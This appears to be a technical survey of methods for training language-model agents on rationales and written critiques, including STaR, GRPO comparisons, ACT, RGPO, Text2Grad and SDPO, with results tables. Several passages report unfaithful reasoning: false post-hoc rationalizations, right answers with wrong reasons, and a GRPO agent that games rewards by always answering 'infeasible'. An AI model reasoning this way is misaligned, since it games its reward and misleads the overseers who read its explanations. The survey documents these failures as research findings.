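An early version of the agent had trained only with correct thoughts, so it had never had to recover from a wrong one. In one test run, it mistakenly decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and kept trying until time ran out at step 2,880. The researchers fixed this by gradually replacing the demonstrator's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

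The thoughts also reliably predicted behavior. Agents almost always announced an action such as picking something up before they did it, and a program that stopped the agent when it announced a forbidden action prevented nearly all violations. But the thoughts in the training data were translated from the plan that produced the solver's moves, whereas people who talk while they work leave things out and sometimes make up reasons afterwards. Hu and Clune hoped to train on narrated online videos, though they warned that an agent could learn persuasive but false rationalizations from them.

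### STaR: a model that writes its own training rationales

Most datasets contain answers without reasons, and paying people to write the reasons is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model write them instead. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the method works like this:

1. The researchers prompt the model with ten worked examples. It then writes a rationale and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions.
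2. A program keeps every rationale that led to the right answer.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer, and the model writes a rationale that leads to it. The program removes the hint before adding the text to the training data.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the rationales they kept. They then return to step 1 with the new model, until accuracy stops improving.

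Steps 2 and 4 resemble a policy gradient with a coefficient of 1 for successes and 0 for failures. With these steps alone, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. Step 3, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, turns some of those failures into training examples.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it to answer directly produced 60.0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, almost the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times larger. On adding two numbers of up to five digits, STaR scored 89.5%, against 76.3% for a model trained without rationales. On grade-school math problems from GSM8K, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%, but rationalization contributed almost nothing.

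This baseline answers immediately, while the STaR model writes out its working before answering, so some of the gain may come from having that working available during the test. The comparison shows that learning to write rationales is useful, but not how much the model learned from them about the questions themselves.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

STaR filters rationales only by whether the final answer is correct. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, whatever rationale it writes first. In one example, the question was what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home. The model correctly answered "tree", but its rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs.

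Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 52% right, including 12% by luck, so about 23% of the rationales that pass the filter come from guesses. With two options per question, the share would be 43%. Zelikman and colleagues list tasks where guessing often succeeds as a limitation and leave the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem.

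Collecting more attempts per question can produce a worse model. A model that guesses at random ten times on a five-option question has an 89% chance of being right at least once. Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling as an alternative to rationalization and found that it consistently gave worse models. On addition, the model learned to write working that degenerated into nonsense, and it stopped improving. The bad reasoning did harm here, although models can sometimes benefit even from deliberately corrupted reasoning traces.

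Rationalization has a related weakness, since a model that is given the answer only has to write something that ends with it. In a variant that left some hints in the training data, one question was about where Billy had waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then chose the hinted answer, "train station".

*EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and warns that it often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

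### Copying successes compared with GRPO

GRPO checks answers the same way as STaR but also learns from failed attempts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which works like STaR without rationalization. The model attempts each problem many times and is then trained on its correct attempts. In both methods the model writes its own reasoning, so the experiment isolates what training does with that reasoning.

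The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of whole numbers, such as removing the odd ones and adding up the digits of the rest. Each answer is a single integer. Chaudhry trained each version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, three times. Chaudhry searched over 27 combinations of settings and training problems for fine-tuning but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO.

| Training problems | Fine-tuning on successes | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
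|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The curated set contained only problems that the untrained model solved some of the time. These are the problems GRPO can learn from, and Chaudhry had predicted that fine-tuning on them alone would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but it did not. GRPO sampled more attempts than fine-tuning on this set, but both methods sampled the same number on the other two sets, where GRPO's lead was similar.

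Training the model to copy its own successes barely changed its accuracy, which was 67.3% before training. One reason is that most successes come from problems the model finds easy. In the mixed set, a third of the problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 copied attempts were for hard problems. Most of GRPO's improvement on that set came from hard problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58%.

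Copying a fixed collection of attempts also limits how far a model can shift toward careful reasoning. Suppose a model reasons carefully in half of its attempts, with 90% success, and guesses in the other half, with 50% success. The filter keeps the successes, 64% of which are careful attempts. A model that learns to reproduce this collection will reason carefully 64% of the time. If the new model makes fresh attempts and the filter runs again, the careful share rises to about 76%. GRPO draws fresh attempts at every step, so it keeps increasing that share.

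Chaudhry tested this with three rounds of fine-tuning, each on attempts by the latest model. The extra rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining gap reflects the combined effects of several differences, including that GRPO also uses failed attempts and has a higher learning rate.

The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on successes nearly matches GRPO when the model makes new attempts at every iteration. One of those studies had about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's training sets had at most 100. GRPO also didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 tries per problem, the untrained model already solved 98%, and GRPO mainly made it succeed on the first try.

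### Reflections grounded in what happened

In an agent's task, a rationale can refer to something that a question-answering model lacks, namely what happens after each possible action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, built their training data around this, without using any reward. They started from demonstrations by an expert and did the following at each step:

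1. The untrained agent proposes a few alternatives to the expert's action.
2. A program carries out the expert's action and each alternative, and records what happens.
3. The same language model reads the situation, the actions and their results, and writes a short internal monologue on why the expert's action is best.
4. The agent trains on the situation as input and the monologue followed by the expert's action as output, mixed with ordinary demonstrations.

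For example, the expert in an online shop might click on a $15 blue shirt while the agent proposes a $30 red one. The monologue would include the fact that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit. A demonstration alone contains only the click on the blue shirt, which could equally reflect a preference for blue.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method without reasons, in which the agent learned to predict the result of each action and then imitated the expert. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The scores are success rates, except for SearchQA, where the score measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one.

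| Environment | Task | Imitation | Predicting results | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Laboratory experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Multi-day itineraries | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Sequences of tool calls | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench | Retail customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | Questions that need several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
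| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Tasks on realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Reflection beat imitation in all eight environments, but much of the benefit seems to come from seeing the results of actions rather than from the written reasons. Predicting results did at least as well as reflection in five of the eight. Reflection was clearly better in ScienceWorld and TravelPlanner, where the agent has to plan many steps ahead or satisfy several constraints.

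A comparison with STaR-style rationales gives the clearest evidence that the content of a rationale matters. The model again explained the expert's actions, but without seeing any alternatives or results. Training on these explanations reduced success from 47.3% to 25.0% in WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% in ALFWorld. Both sets of rationales accompanied correct actions, but their success rates in WebShop differed by 33 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations written without seeing results can contain invented facts, which the agent then learns to repeat.

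The reflections worked best with two to four alternatives per step. With more, some of the alternatives were also good actions, and the model had to explain why they were worse.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the method with reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B reached 83.6% when trained with GRPO alone, slightly below the 85.2% it reached with reflection and no rewards. But reflection used about 21,000 expert steps, and GRPO alone used none. A fairer comparison starts GRPO from agents that have already learned from the expert. GRPO then reached 93.8% after plain imitation, 97.7% after predicting results and 98.5% after reflection. As with the critique training that Zeng and colleagues tested, reasons were most useful as preparation for learning from rewards.

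### Rewarding the choice instead of the explanation

An agent that trains on a reflection learns to reproduce it word for word. In *Agentic Critical Training* (ACT), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data without writing any reflections. ACT shows the model the expert's action and an alternative in random order and tells it to think about which is better. The model can write any reasoning, and it earns a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action. A wrong but permissible choice earns 0.1 in most environments, and an answer in the wrong format receives a penalty of 0.5. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

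At test time the agent must act without a pair of actions to choose between, so the model next learns to imitate the expert in the usual way. Liu and colleagues also trained agents on Early Experience reflections, using the same demonstrations.

| Model | Test | Imitation | Early Experience reflections | ACT, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 85.7 | 86.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, new rooms | 79.9 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
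| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 28.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 32.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | ALFWorld | 62.6 | 42.6 | 74.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | ALFWorld, new rooms | 57.0 | 35.3 | 67.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | WebShop | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | ScienceWorld | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

ACT scored highest in every row, though repeated runs varied so much that Olmo's differences in WebShop mean little. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because when Qwen3-8B trained on more imitation for the additional epochs instead, its ScienceWorld score stayed at 22.0. The reflections lowered Olmo's success in ALFWorld by 20 points compared with plain imitation, so the gains Zhang and colleagues reported don't carry over to every model. However, Liu and colleagues ran this version of the competing method themselves, and its inventors might have got better results.

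Supervised fine-tuning and ACT treat a bad rationale differently. Suppose a reflection on the flight booking gives the right action but a false reason, such as that refundable fares include a checked bag. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word, including the false claim about the bag. Under ACT, a habit of looking at baggage rules becomes more likely only if it leads to better choices than the model's other habits. ACT can therefore reinforce useful reasoning even if nobody has written an example of it. The reward still doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true. A false rationale earns full credit when the choice is right, and with only two options, a blind guess is right half the time.

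Liu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning contributed anything by removing the instruction to think from ACT. They ran this version in a longer pipeline that ended with ordinary reinforcement learning on the task.

| First stage (Qwen3-8B) | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT without the instruction to think | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
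| Supervised fine-tuning on the right choice | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| ACT | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

In WebShop and ScienceWorld, practice at choosing between actions helped only when the model was instructed to think. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, the versions without that instruction did slightly better. DPO, a simpler method that makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one, came within 1.5 points of ACT in WebShop and ScienceWorld. Much of the benefit on these two benchmarks may therefore come from contrasting good and bad actions, with or without written reasoning.

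Liu and colleagues also interfered with the reasoning directly, testing the model on 400 pairs of actions that weren't in its training data. After ACT, the model chose correctly 86.5% of the time when it could write a rationale first and 80.8% when it had to answer immediately, so the rationale influenced the choice, but most pairs didn't require one. When the researchers inserted a plausible rationale for the wrong action, accuracy fell to 50.8%. The original model scored 2.3% under the same treatment.

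The training also affected performance outside household tasks. Qwen3-8B initially scored 51.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 44.6% after imitation training in ALFWorld, but was 51.9% after training on reflections and 53.4% after ACT alone. Copying thousands of short household actions seems to have weakened the model's general reasoning, while training that involved writing out reasons did not.

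### Rationales as temporary hints

ACT needs an expert's action at every step, and ordinary GRPO needs at least one success per group. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) present RGPO, a method for tasks that the model always fails but that have a written solution. RGPO uses the solution as a hint and withdraws it as the model improves. They tested it on reasoning problems, some with images, rather than on agents that use tools.

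In the first pass through the training problems, the model works without help. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the next pass reveals the first part of the solution as a hint, and each further failure reveals another part. A success hides one part again. When a problem has a hint, the model makes some attempts with it and some without. RGPO keeps an attempt made with the hint only if it scores higher than every attempt made without it. The model then trains on the kept attempts as responses to the original problem, with the hint removed. It also trains on the attempts made without the hint, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

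This resembles STaR's rationalization, but the hint is part of a worked solution and appears only where the model needs it. The model also writes its guided attempt in its own words instead of copying the reference solution, which may be too terse or written in a style that a small model struggles to reproduce.

Suppose an unguided attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a guided one with probability $s$. With $K$ unguided and $K_g$ guided attempts, the chance of at least one success is

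$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

If the unguided success rate $p$ is 1%, sixteen unguided attempts include a success about 15% of the time. If eight of the sixteen are guided and each of those succeeds 30% of the time, the chance rises to 95%. The hint improves the odds whenever the guided success rate $s$ is greater than $p$, so a solution with mistakes can still be useful. Hints become shorter on average once the model has a better than even chance of solving the problem in $K$ unguided attempts, which for eight attempts requires a success rate of about 8% per attempt.

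Phan and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with only two responses, that expected training time grows in proportion to $1/p$ for plain GRPO but at most in proportion to $\log(1/p)$ for RGPO, where $p$ is now the initial success rate. Lowering $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes plain GRPO take about 100 times as long but only doubles the upper bound for RGPO. The proof assumes that strong enough hints reliably lead to some successes. In a simulation, GRPO without hints learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones. With real models, RGPO consistently outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on both text and image problems.

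The check on guided attempts, like STaR's filter, uses only the score, so an attempt with bad reasoning can pass if its final answer is right. When the hint includes the end of the solution, the model can copy the final answer and write almost anything before it. The model would then train on unsound reasoning, most likely on the hardest problems, where the hints are longest.

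## Turning written critiques into weight updates

A critique of a failed booking can't serve as a demonstration, because it describes what went wrong. To train on it, a developer has to convert it into something the agent should produce more often or less often. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and they differ mainly in what the model reads during training and what it learns to write. Here they are for the flight booking:

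| Approach | The model reads | The model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the revision | The request | The corrected booking |
| Condition on the critique | The critique and the request | The failed booking that earned the critique |
| Distill the second attempt | The request | The corrected booking, weighted by its score |
| Predict the critique | The request and the failed booking | The critique |
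| Reward particular words | The request | More of the words the critic liked, fewer of those it faulted |
| Predict the outcome in words | The conversation so far | An action revised in light of the prediction |

### Imitating the revised answer

The simplest method is imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which Scheurer and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A person criticizes a model's answer, the model writes several revisions using the critique, and a filter picks the revision that best follows the critique. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write that revision from the original request, without the critique.

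As Song and colleagues point out, revisions that fail contribute nothing to the update, just as with STaR's filter.

Judging by a later comparison, ILF at best roughly matches scalar reinforcement learning. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models with ILF and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to predict rewards. ILF scored 62.3% on programming tests and PPO scored 62.5%. The two methods produced summaries of Reddit posts that were about equally close to human ones. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, ILF scored 30.1 and PPO scored 32.4.

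### Conditioning on the critique

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the critique itself as an input. They trained a feedback-conditional policy to take a critique followed by a request and generate the kind of answer that would receive that critique.

In the offline stage, the untrained model writes eight answers to each problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then critiques one correct answer and one incorrect answer. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce each answer when given its critique followed by the problem. For the booking, the input would be "At step 3 the agent took the cheapest fare without checking the refund terms", followed by the customer's request, and the target would be the failed transcript, including that mistake.

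Training on failed attempts teaches the model to produce them only when the prompt contains an unfavorable critique. At test time, the developer puts a favorable critique, such as "Checked the refund terms before booking; correct and clear," before the request. The model may never have seen that critique paired with a booking, so it must use what it already knows about language to infer what kind of attempt would deserve it.

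If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the critic writes critique $c$ about answer $o$ to request $x$, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\cdot p(c \mid x, o)$$

Suppose the agent books a refundable fare in a quarter of its attempts, and the critic writes a favorable critique after 90% of good bookings and 10% of bad ones. Good bookings with favorable critiques then make up 22.5% of all attempts (0.25 × 0.9), and bad ones with favorable critiques make up 7.5% (0.75 × 0.1). An agent that conditions on a favorable critique will therefore book a refundable fare 75% of the time.

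The online stage repeats the step, starting from the improved model. The model reads a favorable critique, writes new answers, and trains on those answers paired with new critiques of them. If the favorable prompt led to a bad booking, the model trains on that booking paired with a negative critique. In the example, a second round would raise the success rate from 75% to 96%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general reasoning questions, not on multi-step agent tasks. The table shows average accuracy.

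| Training | Five math benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critique conditioning, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critique conditioning, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The method effectively ties with the best scalar baseline in each column. It leads by 0.3 points in both cases, while making four updates per batch of answers instead of one added 3.4 points on the math benchmarks. The tie is still informative because the model never optimizes a score directly. But the pipeline does use scores, since correctness labels determine which answers enter the offline stage, and Luo and colleagues used numerical ratings to assemble the pool of favorable critiques.

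The model learned what the critiques meant. After the offline stage, it solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, when it read a favorable critique. When it read "Incoherent and incomplete", it solved 17.1%, far below the untrained model's 63.8%. This sensitivity also caused a problem when the favorable critiques included praise for concise answers. The model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers had to remove that kind of praise.

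### Learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on two-attempt conversations taught a model to use critiques but did little to improve its first answers. Their method, RL from Text Feedback, adds another training objective, and they proposed two versions of it.

The first version is self-distillation. The agent fails the booking, reads the critique and tries again, this time filtering for refundable fares. Training then raises the probability of that second transcript given only the customer's original request:

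$$\text{change in } w \;\propto\; \big(R(y_1)-\bar R_0\big)\cdot\nabla_w \log\pi_w(y_1\mid x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the request, $y_1$ the second attempt, $R(y_1)$ its score, and $\bar R_0$ the mean score of the first attempts. The critique affects the second attempt but doesn't appear in the formula. SDPO, by contrast, uses the feedback to adjust the model's predictions on the original attempt.

In experiments, scoring second attempts against the mean score of the first attempts clearly worked better than scoring them against their own mean, as standard GRPO would. Suppose that one of four first attempts succeeds, and the other three succeed on the second try after a critique. With the second attempts' mean as the baseline, each would have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the agent would learn nothing from the three corrections. With the first attempts' mean of 0.25 as the baseline, each has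 an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The update is also biased. The agent wrote its second attempt with the critique in its context, so an exact policy gradient would multiply each update by the ratio of the attempt's probability without the critique to its probability with it. On competition mathematics, these two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Song and colleagues dropped the correction because even capped versions made training unstable.

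The second version is feedback modeling. The agent sees the request and its own failed transcript, and learns to predict the critique, such as "At step 3 the agent took the cheapest fare…" This resembles how Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations. Predicting critiques isn't enough by itself. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write GPT-5-nano's brief critiques, its average on the math benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. RL from Text Feedback keeps the reinforcement learning objective and uses more detailed critiques.

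The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, with no critic present.

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, critique and second attempt | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
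| MATH500 (DAPO training set) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath training set) | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

Both versions beat GRPO throughout, by a wide margin on two of the puzzles and by a few points in mathematics. On AIME24, a much harder contest with 30 problems, the gain was less than one problem. They also beat GRPO on creative writing, as judged by language models.

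In Shortest Path, the agent must find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Ordinary GRPO settled into answering "infeasible" every time, which earns a reward whenever a grid has no route. This may be why both GRPO runs ended at about 38%. A critique can help the agent break this habit by pointing out an open square, which gives it a reason to try something else. Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero, is an exception to the general pattern because GRPO with critiques already reached 95.0% on first attempts, leaving little room for the added objectives to improve the result.

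*LANPO* (2025), short for Language-And-Numerical Policy Optimization, separates the two kinds of feedback more strictly. Written reflections on past attempts go into the prompt while the model explores, and only numerical rewards determine the weight update. For example, a note about refund terms would make a successful booking more likely, and the reward would then reinforce that success. But notes about the same problem can reveal its answer, and notes about other problems can distract the model. The model therefore reviews its earlier attempts at a problem without seeing their scores, and takes only relevant, general lessons from other problems. On mathematics, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better when trained with LANPO than with GRPO.

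### Rewarding particular words

Text2Grad turns each critique into rewards for individual phrases. GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a short critique and quotes the phrases it praises or faults. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce the same critiques and quotations. During reinforcement learning, each token gets +1 if it is in a praised phrase, −1 if it is in a faulted phrase and 0 otherwise. PPO then trains the agent on these rewards without showing it the critique.

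In the booking, the choice of the cheapest fare would get −1 and the harmless profile lookup would get 0, which addresses credit assignment directly. But the critic complained that the agent had *not* checked the refund terms, and a missing check has no tokens to mark. The penalty has to fall on tokens the agent did write, and the agent must find the missing step by trial and error. Likewise, in a programming example from the paper, the critique was that a function failed to test two ways of joining a pair of strings, and the penalty fell on an existing loop.

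Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with PPO trained on a scalar reward, and with a version of Text2Grad in which GPT-4o marked the phrases without first writing reasons.

| Test | PPO | Text2Grad without written reasons | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with human ones (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming, average of four tests | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
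| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 82.7% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

Text2Grad beat PPO on all of these tests, and did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Mistral model. More surprisingly, the middle column shows that detailed rewards did worse than a single score on two of the tests when the annotator had skipped the reasoning. The written reasons seem to help by making the annotator choose better phrases.

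In summarization, Text2Grad gave a nonzero reward to about 30% of tokens. Labeling about 70%, including many function words, reduced the score to 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Human critiques from the original dataset worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, with a score of 0.286.

### Written predictions of what will happen

The methods so far need somebody to write the critiques. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own critiques for multi-step tasks.

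In a conventional actor-critic method, the critic is a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. Here the prediction is a text, and one language model plays every part under different prompts:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The model describes what will probably happen afterwards, including whether the task will succeed.
3. From that description, it writes a critique of the action.
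4. It revises the action in light of the critique, and fine-tuning teaches the agent to take the revised action straight away.

Only step 2 needs separate training. Each description's training target combines what actually happened next with the description the model writes from that later point. When the booking fails, the description at step 5 comes to include the failure, which then passes from step 5's description to step 4's, and from step 4's to step 3's. After enough training, when the agent considers the cheapest fare, the critic can predict that this will end with the wrong ticket. The environment supplies only the 0, so the model has to infer that the refund terms were the cause.

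Because each update needs only one step of an attempt, the model can also learn from old attempts, which GRPO normally discards. A version that drew half of each batch from old attempts did about as well as one that used only new ones.

Hong and colleagues trained the agents on retail customer service cases from τ-bench, then tested them on new retail cases and on airline cases, which were absent from training. They also trained agents on twenty questions and competition mathematics. The "ranking" column shows a variant that uses the written critiques only to pick the best of several proposed actions.

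| Model | Task | PPO | GRPO | Ranking | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retail | 31% | 32% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Airline | 14% | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Twenty questions | 17.2% | 18.4% | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 52.3% | 52.5% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Retail | 52% | 49% | 51% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | Airline | 41% | 39% | 36% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | Twenty questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
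| QwQ-32B | Mathematics | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

The smaller model beat both scalar baselines on every task. The larger one made a big gain only in the game of twenty questions. Its 4-point lead over PPO in retail is modest, and its 2-point lead in airline cases is about the size of the sampling error on 500 cases. In mathematics it fell slightly behind PPO. A math answer counts as one action here, so there is no sequence of steps to assign credit across.

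The ranking variant allows a nearly direct comparison between written and scalar feedback, because it has the same kind of critic but uses each critique only as a verdict, much like a score. Letting the model read the critique and revise its action instead raised retail success from 29% to 42% with the small model and from 51% to 56% with the large one. The written critic was worse at predicting success. Its critiques, converted into probabilities of success, explained 33% of the variation in retail results, compared with 41% for a scalar critic trained on the same attempts. Any advantage of the text must therefore come from its advice about what to change.

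### Stronger critics, extra computation and leaked solutions

When training on written critiques beats a scalar baseline, the written reasons may not be the cause. The critic may know more than the learner, the method may use more computation, or the critiques may contain the solutions. These comparisons vary widely in how well they control for such confounds.

| Method | Critic | Computation | Leaked solutions |
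|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy | Also scores the baseline | Similar | Little effect |
| RL from Text Feedback | About 30 times larger than the learner | Matched only against two-attempt GRPO | Reach the learner |
| Text2Grad | GPT-4o, shared with the version without reasons | 9–11% more time per step | Can't reach the learner as text |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | The learner itself | Same number of updates, more generated text | No reference solution to leak |

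Luo and colleagues have the best-controlled comparison with GRPO. GPT-5-nano wrote the critique and the numerical score in the same response, so both methods drew on the same judge, and they tied. Hong and colleagues used no outside critic, so their method couldn't benefit from a better one, and it still won on most tasks.

RL from Text Feedback is the most open to the objection that its gains come from a stronger model's knowledge. Its critic, Qwen3-235B, is far more capable than its learner, Llama, and on the puzzles and math problems GRPO receives only whether an answer is right. GRPO with two attempts is also given the critiques, so access to the critic can't by itself explain the gains. Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with one sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct, and self-distillation then did much worse. Both results show that the content of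 the critiques matters, but not how much of that content is the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problem. The comparison doesn't include Llama fine-tuned on solutions written by Qwen3-235B, which would have been a useful baseline.

**Extra computation.** The two-attempt GRPO baseline gets as many tries per problem as RL from Text Feedback, while single-attempt GRPO gets half as many. The feedback-conditional policy's extra offline stage has a counterpart in the run that fine-tunes on correct answers before GRPO. Wang and colleagues measured a small time overhead in their runs, and the GPT-4o annotations for all three datasets cost about $73.

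Hong and colleagues gave every method 30,720 updates with the same batch size. Their method also writes a prediction, a critique and a revision for each action, which the comparison doesn't count. The method has an advantage when running the environment takes more resources than generating this text, as it can in customer service and web tasks. Two rival methods that learn from text needed five times as many attempts per update and did worse on both retail and airline cases.

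**Leaked solutions.** In RL from Text Feedback, the critic's instructions don't forbid giving the answer. One published critique of a Shortest Path attempt listed every square on the route. Another corrected a sum in a math problem and gave the total, which was the final answer. The critic had no answer key, so it had worked out both solutions itself. The tests use new problems, so an agent can't score by memorizing leaked answers, but such a critique is close to a worked solution from a stronger model.

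Leaks can't be the whole explanation. Before training, Llama solved 3.4% of the Shortest Path problems both on its first attempt and after reading a critique, so it couldn't simply copy what the critic wrote. In mathematics, though, critiques immediately raised its MATH500 accuracy from 37.6% to 58.3%.

A correct second attempt also doesn't guarantee that the model understood the critique. In one logic puzzle, the critic explained the mistake without giving the answer. The model's second attempt had 14 steps, including a truth table and a test for contradictions that it announced but never carried out, and still ended with the right answer. Self-distillation rewards this transcript as much as a sound one, the same weakness that STaR's filter has.

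The other methods are less prone to leaks. The feedback-conditional policy is trained to reproduce the attempt being critiqued, so even if a critique of a wrong answer contains the right one, the model still learns to write the wrong one. The favorable critiques used at test time come from a general pool. In Text2Grad, the agent receives only +1, 0 or −1 per token, although GPT-4o saw failing tests and error messages when it annotated the programs.

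RL from Text Feedback lacks a control in which the learner gets the critic's corrected answer without the explanation. Zeng and colleagues ran that comparison in their customer service experiment, and the critiques still helped.

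## Self-distillation: learning from the model's own reading of feedback

A language model's predictions change when it reads feedback. Self-distillation trains the model to make the changed predictions without the feedback. It can work from the failed attempt and the feedback alone, whereas most ways of training on a critique need extra text, such as a second attempt, before they can update the weights. The best-known version is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026.

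### How SDPO scores an attempt

1. The agent attempts the task several times, as in GRPO.
2. A program or another model returns feedback on each attempt, such as an error report. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the feedback also includes that attempt as a sample solution.
3. The same model reads the task and the feedback, then goes back over the original attempt. At each position, it computes the probability it would now give to every possible next token. It writes nothing new.
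4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback toward those it gives with the feedback.

Researchers call the model with feedback the teacher and the model without it the student, although they are the same network. If $x$ is the task, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the part of the attempt before token $t$, the loss is

$$L=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\pi_w(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

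The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Minimizing this loss amounts to a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v)=\log\pi_w(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi_w(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

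GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

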